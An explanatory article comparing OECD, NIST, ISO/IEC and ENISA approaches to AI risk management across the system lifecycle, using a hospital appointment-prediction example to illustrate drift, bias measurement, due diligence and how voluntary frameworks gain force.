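# AI Risk Management Frameworks Across the Lifecycle: OECD, NIST, ISO/IEC and ENISA Compared, and Their Use in Regulated Sectors

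## AI risk management, the lifecycle and the kinds of rules involved

AI risk management is the work of finding out what harm an AI system could do, reducing that harm, and keeping watch over what remains, from the first plan for the system until somebody switches it off. The term "AI system" covers a good deal: a bank's credit score and a hospital's scan reader as well as a chatbot. (In recent US federal documents "SI" means the same technology. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Donald Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".)

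Much of the written advice on AI risk management comes from five bodies, none of which can fine a company. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a forum in which 38 member governments compare and coordinate their policies. It can adopt Decisions that bind its members, but its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), like all OECD Recommendations, is a political commitment without legal force.

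The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US national measurement institute and part of the Department of Commerce. It has no regulatory powers and, according to StandardsPortal's *U.S. Standards System*, no control over what other federal agencies do about standards.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical technology, are non-governmental bodies in which experts from many countries write standards by consensus. They publish their AI standards jointly under the label ISO/IEC. These standards are voluntary unless a law, a customer or an employer requires them.

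ENISA, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity, advises EU institutions and member states on security and drafts certification schemes for the European Commission. It cannot order a product off the market, so its advice on AI can be enforced only through EU law and national authorities.

### One cycle, several vocabularies

Nearly all the frameworks are based on a risk management cycle that is older than modern AI. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard ISO 31000, divides this cycle into setting the context; identifying, analysing and evaluating the risks; treating them; and monitoring the result.

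A teacher planning to take thirty eight-year-olds to a river for an afternoon first sets the context by writing down who is coming, what the outing is for, and what harm the school will accept. The school may accept grazed knees but not a child in deep water, and that limit is its risk tolerance. The teacher then identifies what could go wrong, such as wasps, sunburn, or a child wandering off or falling in, and analyses each risk by asking how likely it is and how bad it would be. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) combines the same two quantities in its definition of risk, though there are competing definitions.

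Evaluation compares the answers with the tolerance. Hats are enough for sunburn, which is likely but mild. Falling in is unlikely but could be fatal, so the plan has to change. Treatment means adding controls, which are measures that reduce a risk or keep it at a set level, such as choosing a shallower stretch of river and having one adult for every five children. The teacher could also avoid the risk by visiting a museum instead. If the outing goes ahead, a child may still slip on a wet stone. This remaining risk is called residual risk, and somebody has to accept it knowingly. Monitoring includes checking the water level that morning, counting heads, and noting for next year that the bank was muddy, which starts the cycle again.

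The frameworks differ more in their words for these steps than in the steps. The OECD lined the terms up in the glossary of its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, where "due diligence" means the continuing process by which a business identifies, prevents, tracks and remedies harm linked to it:

| Step | ISO 31000 | NIST | OECD due diligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the context | Scope, context and criteria | Map | Identify |
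| Identify, analyse, evaluate | Risk assessment | Measure | Assess |
| Treat | Risk treatment | Manage | Cease, prevent, mitigate, remedy |
| Monitor | Monitoring and review | Within Govern | Track |

The frameworks match only roughly. The OECD treats remedying harm that has already occurred as part of risk management, and considers that other frameworks cover this less fully.

### Seven stages, and what can go wrong at each

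The frameworks add the AI system lifecycle, the stages of a system's existence, to show when in a project to run the risk management cycle. The OECD Recommendation, which governments last revised in May 2024, lists seven stages: planning and design, data, model building, testing and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, and retirement. The OECD wants the people who build and run AI to manage risk at every stage.

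A hospital that wants software to predict which patients will miss their appointments, for example, can run into problems at several stages of the lifecycle. In planning and design, managers decide what the prediction is for, and a bad choice can go undetected in every later test. If they use it to double-book the slots of patients who probably won't come, the patients with the worst bus connections will face the longest waits when they do turn up, even if the predictions are accurate. In the data stage, the team might gather past bookings only from the main site because the two branch clinics kept paper diaries, so the records would represent only some of the patients. In model building, if the team adapts a model that someone else made, the hospital takes on its flaws. NIST warns that pre-trained models can raise statistical uncertainty and make bias harder to manage. In testing, the team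 may report a single accuracy figure and miss that the model does badly on patients over eighty. This is one reason NIST recommends that the people who check a model should not be the people who built it.

At deployment, the software has to work with the hospital's existing systems. If the old booking program writes dates with the day first and the new software reads the month first, it will score the wrong dates for part of every month without reporting an error. During operation and monitoring, clerks who used to phone patients about transport may come to rely on the score and stop phoning. At retirement, technicians may switch off the software without knowing that another department uses its daily output to plan staffing. The supplier may also still hold the patient records.

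The OECD notes that the phases are often iterative and need not come in order. After a poor test result, for example, a team goes back to the data. The division into seven phases is also a convention. In 2019 the OECD had four, with design, data and models together in one. *AI system lifecycle*, a page of Australian government guidance, has three: discover, operate and retire. *The AI Lifecycle expanded to illustrate per-phase considerations*, from the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, has the same first six stages as the OECD, but its seventh is an evaluation of real-world performance instead of retirement.

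A mistake at one stage often comes to light only at a later one. Researchers at MIT used a language model to sort the contents of AGORA, a collection of AI governance documents, by lifecycle stage. Mentions of risk clustered at deployment and at operation and monitoring, not at data collection. An automated count of mentions is crude evidence, but it fits the hospital's case, in which the branch clinics would complain in the sixth stage about a gap that opened in the second.

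### Why release is not the end

Unlike most ordinary software, an AI system can get worse without anyone changing it, because its quality depends on how well its training data match the conditions in which it is used. Losing that match is called drift. In data drift, the inputs change, as when a hospital opens an evening clinic and younger patients with jobs start to come. In concept drift, the inputs look the same but their relationship to the outcome changes. Once the hospital sends text reminders, for example, a patient's record of missed appointments from before the reminders is much less useful for predicting whether they will miss another. NIST gives drift as a reason why AI systems may need more frequent maintenance than traditional software. ISO/IEC 5338, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes*, accordingly includes continuous validation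 and retraining among its processes.

The way a system is used can also change. A manager who is short of specialist appointments may start to offer them only to patients who the software predicts will attend. The scheduling software is then being used to ration care, which nobody has tested it for, even though its code has not changed. NIST points out that the organisation using a model may not recognise that its use carries different risks from those the developer had in mind, while the developer often has no information about how customers use the product. In 2024, governments revised the OECD Recommendation to say that safeguards should also address uses outside the intended purpose and deliberate or accidental misuse.

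Supplier updates are perhaps the hardest changes to notice. If the hospital's software sends its queries to a model on a supplier's servers, the supplier can replace that model overnight. The hospital chose its cut-off score by testing the old model, so the same score may pick out different patients with the new one. The supplier may also measure risk differently from the hospital, or not disclose how it measures risk. In security, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, in support of continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

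### Five kinds of document

A good way to tell the documents in this field apart is to ask what happens to a company that ignores them.

A principle has no direct consequences. The OECD Recommendation sets out principles, such as that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifecycle, without specifying how to achieve them. The OECD counts 47 adherents and expects them to do their best to implement the principles domestically.

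A voluntary framework gives more detail on method. NIST's framework divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and each function into outcomes, which organisations adapt to their own situations. Companies are not required to use the framework, and NIST does not check on those that do.

A certifiable standard sets requirements precise enough for an outsider to check. ISO/IEC 42001 sets such requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI work. An independent body audits the organisation and issues a certificate if the requirements are met. A company that ignores the standard does not get the certificate and may lose customers who want to see one. ISO 31000, by contrast, consists of guidelines and does not lead to certification.

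A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Following it is optional, but once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity with that law. Other companies must show by other means that they meet the law.

Binding law is the simplest kind of rule. The EU AI Act places duties on those who develop AI systems and those who use them professionally, and authorities can impose fines for breaches. Supervisory guidance is close to law but harder to classify. It sets out what a regulator's examiners expect to find, often in a formally non-binding text. One example is SR 26-2, the US Federal Reserve's April 2026 guidance on model risk, the losses or bad decisions that come from a wrong or misused model. *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services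 Implementation Guide* (2026), a handbook from the consultancy Data Science & Engineering Experts, describes SR 26-2 as non-binding. Even so, a bank that departs from such guidance should expect to explain itself to its supervisor.

### How a voluntary text gains force

A text can move from one of these categories towards another without any change to its wording, most simply through a contract. If the hospital's purchase agreement obliges the supplier to follow NIST's framework, a supplier that doesn't is in breach, even though NIST is not a party to the agreement. Procurement rules have the same effect on a larger scale when a ministry or a big company accepts bids only from certified suppliers. The OECD (2026) reports that business customers increasingly include AI risk management in their procurement, but it gives no figures and makes the point while arguing the business case for its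 own guidance.

Supervisors influence the use of frameworks less visibly. According to the guide by Data Science & Engineering Experts, no financial regulator has adopted the NIST framework as a rule, but supervisors' expectations on validation, monitoring and fairness are so close to it that a single programme can meet them all. The firm advises on such programmes, so it has an interest in saying this. Still, a bank has reason to organise its records around a framework that its examiners are likely to know.

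A voluntary framework gains the most force when the law refers to it, because the state then backs the borrowed wording. The OECD says the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations are among those that use its definitions of an AI system and its lifecycle in legislation, regulation or guidance. It also reports that expectations from its standards on responsible business conduct are entering legal requirements, but it tells companies not to rely on its AI guidance as a blueprint for compliance. This caution is sensible because lawmakers who borrow from a voluntary text usually take part of it and add their own conditions.

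### Four disagreements

The broad agreement on cycle and stages leaves room for four disputes, and they matter a good deal in practice.

Frameworks differ on whose risk counts. In ISO 31000, risk management is a way to direct and control an organisation, whereas OECD due diligence starts from harm to people, society and the environment. A hospital that considered only its own risk could protect itself well against lawsuits and still do nothing for patients with poor bus connections.

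They also differ on what assurance proves. Assurance is the evidence that a system or process meets stated requirements. An auditor may correctly confirm that the hospital holds its review meetings and keeps its records while the model still performs poorly for patients over eighty.

Rules can also be general or specific to a sector. NIST wrote its framework for every sector, but tells organisations to follow any risk criteria their own sector already has. Banks, medical device makers and airlines had detailed rules long before there were AI frameworks, and it isn't obvious how much a general framework adds for them, or whether it hinders them.

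The last dispute is over whether the seven-stage lifecycle suits every kind of AI system. The stages make sense for a hospital that plans, tests and releases one system for one purpose. They fit less easily when thousands of others build on a developer's general-purpose model for uses the developer could not have listed in advance, or when an AI agent uses tools to pursue a goal with little human direction. It is still unsettled whether such systems need an adjusted lifecycle or a different way of organising the work.

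## The OECD: due diligence on harm to people and society

The OECD's guidance on AI takes a broad view of who can be harmed and which companies should address that harm. It is based on two older texts, one on AI and one on multinational companies.

The OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI, better known as the AI Principles, has five principles for everyone who builds or uses AI and five recommendations for governments. After the May 2024 revision, ministers told the OECD's Digital Policy Committee to write the practical guidance that the principles lack.

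The OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises are much older. The OECD adopted them in June 1976 and last updated them in 2023, according to its *Responsible business for a world in transition* (2026). They are recommendations from governments to companies on human rights, labour, the environment, bribery, disclosure and consumer interests, and they now also call for due diligence on harm from science, technology and innovation. According to ERI's *OECD Responsible Business Outlook 2026* (2026), a summary from Kazakhstan, 52 countries adhere to the Guidelines.

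The OECD combined the Guidelines and the AI Principles in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published on 19 February 2026. The method comes from the Guidelines, and companies use the AI Principles as the outcomes against which they assess their risks. According to *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*, a post on the organisation's AI policy site, all the member countries, 17 partner governments and the EU back the text, but it is voluntary. The OECD tells companies to obey domestic law first and adds that its recommendations may go further.

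### Six steps

The OECD took its six steps from general guidance that it wrote in 2018 for all industries, and added examples for AI. The steps run at the same time and repeat, so a company doesn't finish one before it starts the next. For the company that sells a hospital its appointment software, they could look like this:

1. Embed responsible conduct in policies and management. The company sets thresholds for low, medium and high severity and likelihood before it has a product to defend. A manager with a delivery date to meet then can't decide on the day what counts as serious.
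2. Identify and assess harm. Every new system goes through a short questionnaire, and any sign of high risk triggers a full assessment. A question about whether the output affects access to health care would catch the appointment software.
3. Cease, prevent or mitigate. The company releases the software gradually, in one clinic before the whole hospital, and widens access as evidence about the risks comes in. If severe harm is imminent or already happening, it stops until it can manage the risk.
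4. Track the results. The company measures performance in conditions like those of real use. It records declines that patients and clerks report as well as those that show up in its own figures.
5. Communicate. The company publishes the significant risks it found, how it ranked them, and the uses for which the software is unsuitable. It may hold back commercial secrets, but should still make a good-faith effort to inform people.
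6. Remedy. The company tries to put people back where they would have been without the harm. A patient who lost a slot to double-booking might get an early replacement. Other remedies on the OECD's list are money, medical or psychological care, an apology, and a guarantee against repetition, which can mean shutting the system down.

The OECD expects firms to improve their due diligence, not to perfect it. It expects less of small firms than of large ones, and suggests that small firms share the cost through industry initiatives.

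### Which companies should act

The guidance covers three groups of companies. Suppliers of inputs provide what goes into an AI system, such as data, labelling, code, computing power, chips and money. Companies active in the lifecycle plan, build, test, deploy or run the system, and a company that modifies an existing model and redeploys it may belong here too. Users are all the businesses that rely on AI in their own operations, products or services, from banks to manufacturers. (In the OECD's vocabulary, to deploy a system is to make it available for use. A "deployer" under the EU AI Act is closer to what the OECD calls a user.)

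One company can belong to several groups. A hospital that buys appointment software is a user, but if its technicians adapt the model and deploy the new version, it also does a developer's work. Most of the OECD's examples concern companies active in the lifecycle. The OECD expects users to weigh the risks of AI against their other risks, so a clothing maker with a harmless chatbot could reasonably focus on fire safety in its factories.

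The OECD counts investors as suppliers because money is an input. It suggests that they question the companies they fund and, if that fails, vote against directors or sell their stake. In practice, investors may struggle to tell which companies to question. Eight months after the guidance came out, Caira, Fitzjohn-Sykes, Fehlinger and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?* that investors still lacked a common way to check whether AI companies follow the AI Principles. AI received 61% of all venture capital in 2025, according to the same paper.

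### How close a company is to the harm

The OECD distinguishes three ways a company can be involved in a harm, and what the company should do depends on which one applies. In the table, "leverage" means influence over a business partner.

| Involvement | When it applies | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | Its own activity produces the harm | Stop or prevent the harm, and remedy what has happened |
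| Contributes | Its activity produces the harm together with others' activities, or leads, helps or encourages someone else to cause it; the contribution must be substantial | Stop or prevent its own part, remedy that part, and use leverage to reduce the remaining risk |
| Directly linked | A business partner causes the harm, which is connected with the company's own operations, products or services | Use leverage so that the partner prevents or reduces the harm and provides remedy |

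One of the OECD's scenarios shows how the test works. Company X sells software that monitors workers through cameras, emails, the programs on their laptops and internal messages. It can flag fatigue, aggression towards colleagues and frequent negative remarks about the employer. Company A, which has reportedly been fined for union busting and for monitoring workers without their informed consent, buys the software for a warehouse. It then uses the results in decisions to dismiss workers it believes are organising a union.

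Company A causes the harm. The OECD gives three reasons why Company X contributes to it: the product's intended use was likely to do harm, its design lacked sufficient safeguards, and the customer's record made harm more likely. Although Company X did not dismiss anyone itself, it should therefore stop contributing to the harm and help remedy it.

The OECD then considers a different customer, a university that gets access to the same software for a study of productivity but also monitors its own staff without their informed consent. Here Company X does not contribute to the harm, because the use that the university reported was unlikely to do harm and nothing marked the university as a risky customer. The two cases differ in what Company X could have foreseen before it supplied the software, which gives a seller good reason to find out who its customers are. The OECD doesn't say which category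 Company X falls into here. Under its definitions, X would presumably still be directly linked to the harm and should press the university to stop, for example by withholding updates or customer support.

A company's involvement in a harm can also change over time. In another scenario, Company Y is developing a system to detect skin cancer and buys labelled images from Company B. Many of B's workers report that graphic images have damaged their mental health, and B offers them no support. Company Y is only directly linked to this harm. If it keeps buying from B and does nothing about the harm, it may come to contribute to it, and would then be responsible for providing remedy itself.

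The weakest part of the scheme is probably the leverage that customers have over suppliers. The OECD treats ending a business relationship as a last resort, and concedes that this may be impossible with chip makers and developers of general-purpose models because there are so few. A hospital that objects to something a large model developer does has little influence over it. When a customer can't leave, the OECD recommends that it record the problem internally, keep monitoring, and revisit its decision when circumstances change. The OECD also suggests concentrating checks on "control points", the few companies that much of the industry does business with. That would help if those companies do their own due diligence well, but it wouldn't give a small customer more influence over them.

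### Which harm comes first

No company can deal with every harm at once, so the OECD asks companies to rank harms by severity and likelihood. Severity has three parts and refers to the harm to people or the environment, not the cost to the company.

Scale is how grave the harm is, and one of the OECD's examples is a system that helps set the length of prison sentences. Scope is how far the harm reaches, as when biased recommendations in a welfare service lead to cancelled payments for thousands of families. Irremediability is how hard it would be to restore people to their earlier situation, as when a chatbot recommends self-harm to a user. The OECD illustrates likelihood with a hypothetical chatbot that 20% of users say shares violent content.

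There is no formula for combining these factors. If one risk is unlikely but very severe and another is very likely but milder, a company should show that it considers and monitors both, and that it has a process to respond to whichever it judges more significant at the time. The appointment software might make many patients wait an extra week, a nuisance the hospital can put right. It might also, very occasionally, cause someone to miss a cancer check-up that a later appointment can't make up for. The OECD's factors distinguish these two harms but don't determine which one the supplier should tackle first. Once the supplier has dealt with the most significant risk, it should move on to the rest.

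This leaves much to the company's judgement. As safeguards, the company should consult the people at risk about the ranking and publish its reasons, so that others can challenge the ranking.

### What the approach adds

The best argument for the OECD's approach is that AI often harms people whom the company running the system never meets. A supplier that looked only at its own operations and customers could miss the worker who labels disturbing images, or the town whose scarce water cools a data centre. The OECD considers the key difference between its due diligence and other frameworks' risk management to be that due diligence explicitly includes business relationships. The guidance covers most of the value chain but leaves out the mining of raw materials and the manufacture of hardware components, which the OECD treats in separate documents.

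The OECD claims to cover stakeholder engagement, as well as remedy, more fully than other frameworks do. It defines engagement as a two-way exchange in good faith, in which people receive complete information and can give their views before the company makes major decisions that may affect them. It argues that companies benefit too. For example, a developer of medical AI might learn from doctors and patients that they prefer interpretable results to a small gain in accuracy. The OECD accepts that a company with hundreds of systems can't do this for each one, and that engagement on individual products may be practical only where risks are high.

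The claim about remedy seems to hold for the best-known frameworks. The OECD's cross-references have no entry under this step for NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or the EU AI Act. However, the OECD drew up this comparison itself, and it is incomplete. It omits the Council of Europe's method for assessing AI systems, which the OECD says elsewhere in the same text has a part on access to remedies.

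### Where people can complain

Countries that adhere to the Guidelines maintain national contact points, offices that promote the Guidelines and handle complaints about companies. Any person or organisation can complain to the contact point in a country where the company operates or is based. The complaint can concern the company's conduct anywhere in the world. A dismissed warehouse worker could therefore complain about Company X in X's home country, even if the warehouse is on another continent.

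The contact point can then offer mediation or conciliation. When the case ends, it must publish a final statement and can add recommendations. The OECD expects its AI guidance to inform these decisions, so complainants have something specific to measure a company against.

But Company X's participation is voluntary, and a contact point cannot fine it or order it to compensate anyone. If X refuses to take part, the worker may end up with only a public statement. The statement can embarrass a company, but it will matter much less to one that doesn't care about its reputation, investors or customers. A worker who wants an enforceable order has to go to court and show that the company broke a law.

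### What the critics say

OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that follows the Guidelines, campaigned for two years for the strongest possible text and was disappointed with the result. Its main complaint is that the guidance fails to list and illustrate the wide range of harms that AI can do to human rights, workers, the environment, competition and society. It also objects that the OECD says too little about governments' use of AI and its possible misuse by repressive regimes. It also wanted the OECD to state explicitly the gaps in rival standards that the text only implies.

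The OECD deliberately left out a list of harms. It calls its approach "risk-agnostic" and says that this will keep the text from going out of date, since each company has to identify its own priorities anyway. The guidance does list high-risk uses from other frameworks, such as sorting job applications, scoring credit and checking asylum claims. Companies can use that list to decide which systems to examine, but it doesn't cover what could go wrong with them. The concern about going out of date also doesn't seem a strong reason to leave out harms that are already familiar. *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*, the post that presents the text to businesses, names several: low pay and psychological distress among data workers, the energy and water that data centres use, leaks of personal data, and deepfakes.

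The trade unions were harsher. In *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, Veronica Nilsson, who heads the unions' advisory committee to the OECD (TUAC), calls the text "little more than a collection of broadly available information". She says it makes no reference to the risks AI poses to people at work and does not acknowledge the use of AI against freedom of association. This goes too far, since the scenario of Company X and Company A is about exactly that, and the OECD also suggests giving workers rights over data about them and a way to raise grievances. The unions' request for specific steps is more justified, because the OECD offers its measures as examples from which a company may choose, and a union can't easily hold an employer to an option. TUAC also objects that the guidance does not recognise that collective agreements can regulate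 AI.

OECD Watch still considers the guidance useful because it applies all six steps to AI, including matters that many parallel laws and standards miss. OECD Watch also welcomes that the guidance covers suppliers, developers and users, and that it emphasises engagement at every step. It advises campaigners to cite the guidance in complaints and in policy work on AI harms.

### The promised online tool

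Some of the missing detail was due to follow online. The OECD planned a tool to help companies understand AI risks and compare national frameworks with the guidance. Australia's national contact point announced that the tool would launch in the week of 29 June to 3 July 2026, during the Guidelines' fiftieth anniversary celebrations. OECD Watch also expected models showing how to apply the guidance to specific risks and groups of users.

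As of early December 2026, the promised AI tool does not seem to have appeared. The OECD's agenda for the anniversary forum instead lists the launch of a "Policy Navigator" with examples of how governments promote responsible business. The OECD did publish a comparison tool at about that time, but apparently not the promised one. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Global* (2026), the OECD describes it as a mapping of policies on social and environmental due diligence. The Croatian National Contact Point for Responsible Business Conduct's *OECD Launches New Tool for Comparing Due Diligence Policies* (2026) adds that it compares 20 policies against the six steps. Neither description mentions AI. The tools menu on the OECD's AI site, shown above the December article *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, includes an incident monitor and a policy toolkit but nothing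 for due diligence. For now, companies have to rely on the comparisons in the February text, which the OECD can't update as easily as a website.

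## NIST: voluntary outcomes that each organisation adapts

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, published on 26 January 2023, describes results that an organisation should achieve and mostly leaves the organisation to work out how. NIST starts from what a well-run organisation would have in place, rather than from a company's responsibility for harm, as the OECD does. Congress had called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020.

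### Four functions and 72 outcomes

The framework has four functions. Govern applies to the whole organisation and to every stage of the lifecycle, while Map, Measure and Manage can be applied to one system at a time. NIST divides the functions into 19 categories, and those into 72 subcategories.

| Function | What it covers | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, responsibilities, training and culture, including how the organisation handles suppliers | 6 | 19 |
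| Map | What a system is for, where people will use it, and whom it could help or harm | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Testing before release, monitoring afterwards, and checks on the measurements themselves | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Whether to go ahead, which risks to treat first, and how to respond when something goes wrong | 4 | 13 |

A subcategory is usually a single sentence describing a finished state. Under Govern 1.6, for example, the organisation has a way to keep an inventory of its AI systems, and under Govern 1.7 it has a procedure for retiring them safely. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), an organisation may choose only some of the subcategories, as they are not a checklist. NIST expects most users to begin with Govern and then Map. By then they should know enough to make a first decision on whether to build or buy the system at all. They can take the functions in another order,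 and should return to them as things change.

### Seven characteristics of a trustworthy system

The outcomes under Measure refer to seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should do its job correctly and consistently ("valid and reliable" in NIST's terms), be safe, and withstand attacks and failures ("secure and resilient"). Someone should be answerable for it, and information about it should be available ("accountable and transparent"). People should be able to understand how it works and what its output means ("explainable and interpretable"). It should also protect privacy and be fair, which includes controlling harmful bias. NIST treats validity and reliability as a precondition for the rest, since a system that does its job badly can't be trustworthy.

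NIST distinguishes three terms that have similar meanings in ordinary English. Transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability concerns how the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it reached that decision and what the output means for the user.

Bias also has a broader meaning here than in everyday speech, and it doesn't require a prejudiced person. In the hospital that predicts missed appointments, the poor bus service in some districts would be a systemic bias, and the missing records from the branch clinics would be a statistical one. If clerks trust a score because it came from a computer, that is a human-cognitive bias.

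The characteristics can conflict. The hospital might delete patients' addresses to protect their privacy, and then be unable to check whether people with poor bus connections wait longer. NIST says that analysis can reveal such a trade-off but can't settle it, because the answer depends on the values at stake. The organisation should be open about its choice and able to justify it.

### One risk through all four functions

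Suppose the hospital worries that the software will wrongly flag patients over eighty as likely to miss their appointments, and that these patients will lose out when staff double-book their slots. One subcategory from each function shows how much NIST specifies.

Govern 1.3 calls for a process that matches the amount of risk management to the organisation's risk tolerance. The hospital might require a full review of any software that affects access to appointments. A hospital with a higher risk tolerance could reserve full reviews for software that affects treatment and still achieve the outcome.

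Map 5.1 calls for a record of how likely and how large each impact is. NIST suggests drawing on past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. It doesn't prescribe a scale, so the hospital can write "moderate" or estimate the number of patients affected per month.

Measure 2.11 calls for the hospital to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. Those results can depend heavily on the method it chooses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 older patients and 300 of 1,000 younger patients miss their appointments. In both groups, the software correctly flags 90% of the patients who miss their appointments and wrongly flags 10% of those who attend. The two groups have the same error rates, but a flag is wrong half the time for older patients (90 of 180 flags) and only about a fifth of the time for younger ones (70 of 340).

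NIST doesn't say which of these measures to use or how large a gap is too large. The hospital could report only the favourable one and still claim to have achieved Measure 2.11. Measure 1.2 might help, because it calls for regular reviews of whether the metrics are appropriate, but the hospital conducts those reviews itself.

Manage 1.3 calls for a documented response to each high-priority risk. The hospital can mitigate the risk, for example by never double-booking patients over eighty. It can also transfer the risk, avoid it by dropping the software, or accept it. Under Manage 2.1 it should consider alternatives that don't use AI, such as having clerks phone patients the day before, which might work just as well.

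Two hospitals could go through all of this conscientiously and end up with different software, different limits and different waiting times for the elderly.

### The Playbook and profiles

NIST's Playbook is an online companion to the framework that suggests actions for achieving each outcome. Like the framework, it is voluntary, and organisations can use whichever suggestions suit them. NIST released the first complete version on 30 March 2023 and planned to update it more often than the framework.

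A profile adapts the framework to one setting, technology or use. NIST's examples include a profile for hiring and one for fair housing. An organisation can also write a current profile, which describes how it manages AI risk today, and a target profile, which describes how it wants to manage that risk. The difference between the two becomes a work plan. The hospital's current profile might record that nobody checks results by age, while its target profile includes a check every quarter. Cross-sectoral profiles cover technologies and activities common to many industries, such as large language models or buying software.

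NIST prescribes no template, so other organisations can write profiles too. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page.

### The Generative AI Profile

The best-known profile is the one for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or code. NIST published it on 26 July 2024. It covers 12 risks that are particular to generative AI or that generative AI makes worse:

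| Risk | What could happen |
|---|---|
| CBRN information | People get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | The system presents false content with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | The system makes threats, incitement or advice on self-harm easier to produce |
| Data privacy | The system reveals or infers personal information |
| Environmental impacts | Training and running models use a lot of energy |
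| Harmful bias and homogenisation | Output is worse for some groups, stereotyped or too uniform |
| Human-AI configuration | People rely on a system too much, or treat it as a person |
| Information integrity | False or misleading material spreads widely |
| Information security | Attackers use the system as a tool, or attack the system itself |
| Intellectual property | Output copies protected works |
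| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | People create sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Data or models from suppliers bring in flaws that are hard to trace |

The list includes both faults in the system, such as confabulation, and problems that usually require a person's intent, such as abusive imagery. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a law firm's summary, notes NIST's concern about highly realistic deepfakes of real people.

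NIST attaches suggested actions to the framework's existing subcategories. Under Measure 2.5, which concerns validity and reliability, it suggests verifying the sources and citations in a system's output, both before release and during monitoring. If the hospital had a chatbot that answered patients' questions from its leaflets, a nurse could check that each cited leaflet exists and supports the answer. This suggestion is much more concrete than Measure 2.5 itself, but NIST lets the hospital decide how many answers the nurse should check and how many wrong answers are acceptable.

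### The case for leaving so much open

The framework's main attraction is its flexibility. A village clinic with one purchased system can pick a handful of outcomes, while a bank with hundreds of systems can work through all 72. Both can fit the work into their existing privacy and cybersecurity practices. The framework also gives them a common vocabulary, which helps when the clinic has to ask a supplier difficult questions. Because NIST names no particular techniques, the framework doesn't become obsolete whenever the technology changes.

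NIST also drafted the framework unusually openly. It requested information in July 2021, published a concept paper that December and two drafts in 2022, and held workshops along the way. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, an overview on its AI resource site, reports that more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed. NIST published the comments online, so anyone can see what each contributor asked for.

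Open drafting is a reason to expect that the framework is practical and that no single industry wrote it, but it isn't evidence that the framework reduces harm. In 2023 NIST left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work, including how to measure whether AI systems become more trustworthy.

### A framework that nobody can fail

One objection to the framework is that an organisation cannot fail it, because it has no thresholds or outside checks. Each organisation sets its own risk tolerance, chooses its outcomes and metrics, and judges its own results. The framework would not prohibit the hospital from accepting a flag that is wrong half the time for older patients.

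The NIST framework includes something like a stopping rule, under which development and deployment should cease safely when severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or catastrophic risks are present. Measure 2.6 also requires the remaining risk to stay within the organisation's tolerance, so a hospital that sets a strict limit and exceeds it has failed by its own standard. However, the hospital could have set a looser limit, and NIST does not inspect organisations for compliance.

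The framework sets no numerical risk limit, partly because NIST considers the acceptable level of risk to depend heavily on the context, the use and the law, and expects it to change over time. A wrong flag from an AI system matters more in a cancer clinic than in a stop-smoking class, and a single limit would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. Where a sector or regulator already has limits, NIST wants organisations to follow those rather than a competing set. NIST also notes that experts don't yet agree on robust ways to measure AI risk and that organisations can game a metric. With a numerical threshold, organisations might pass by choosing the most convenient test.

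These are good reasons not to impose a single risk tolerance on everyone, but weaker reasons for letting each organisation keep its own private. Map 1.5 calls for the organisation to determine and document its risk tolerance, but not to publish it. If NIST had also called for publication, patients or journalists could at least compare hospitals' risk tolerances.

NIST says that using the framework alone won't create the accountability, culture or incentives that risk management needs, and that these depend on commitment from senior leaders. The framework is therefore most useful to organisations that already want to manage their risks. Others need pressure from a customer, a supervisor or a law.

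### The revision and the new name

NIST had planned to formally review the framework by 2028, with input from the AI community. Before then, according to a notice on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told NIST in the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

How much the framework changes depends on how NIST interprets the instruction. Diversity, equity and inclusion appear by name in Govern 3, and Map 1.2 mentions demographic diversity in the teams that assess a system. Misinformation and climate change don't appear by name in any of the 72 subcategories, although Measure 2.12 covers environmental impact. A narrow edit would therefore leave most of the framework alone, including the evaluation of fairness and bias under Measure 2.11, though a broader edit could reach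 that evaluation too. The Generative AI Profile could lose more if NIST applies the instruction there, because information integrity and environmental impacts are two of its 12 risks. The changes did not come from the kind of open consultation that produced version 1.0.

As of early December 2026, version 1.0 still appears to be current. AI Security Wire's *NIST Publishes AI RMF 2.0 with New Guidance on Adversarial Machine Learning* reports that version 2.0 is out, but NIST's own site still described the revision as in progress in August 2026.

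President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" or "SI". Under the order, the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*).

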